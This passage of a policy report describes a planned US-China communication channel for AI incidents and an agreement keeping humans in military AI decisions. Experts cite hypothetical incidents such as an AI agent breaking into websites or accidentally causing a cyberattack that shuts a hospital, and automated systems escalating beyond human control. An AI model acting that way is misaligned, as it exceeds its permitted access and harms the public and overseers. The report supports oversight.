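The United States and China have started to build something similar for AI. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, in talks that excluded chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Five days later, after Trump met Xi, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (Khaleej Times, 2026, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*). The dialogue was due to meet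 by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

The announcement left out most of the details the channel would need to work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) ("US and China agree on a communication channel for AI incidents") notes that the White House gave no starting date and did not say which incidents would count or what information each side would share.

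VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports experts' views on which incidents the two countries might use the planned channel for. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents from deliberate attacks, and thinks both leaders should hear quickly about any incident involving nuclear command systems.

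Triolo also recognizes that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. In the Medicare case, a hotline between Canberra and Washington would have been useless until OpenAI told one of the two governments.

Progress since September has been slow. On 10 November Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but the White House had announced much the same thing six weeks earlier. He also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer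 China-US relations* (2026). Disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The main AI agreement Bessent described afterwards was that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. The article gives no opening date for the incident channel. The two presidents planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

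The Shenzhen agreement extends one from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It could prevent the worst kind of accident, in which two automated systems escalate faster than anyone can intervene. But Bessent mentioned no way to verify it, and covert sabotage of a training run may not count as a major military operation.

A working channel would still help only if the other side answered. In February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and China declined. Triolo thinks an AI channel could survive periods of tension if both sides trusted it to protect sensitive information. Technical staff who already spoke every week about minor incidents would be more likely to answer during a serious one, and could at least tell each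 other if a data centre fire was an accident.
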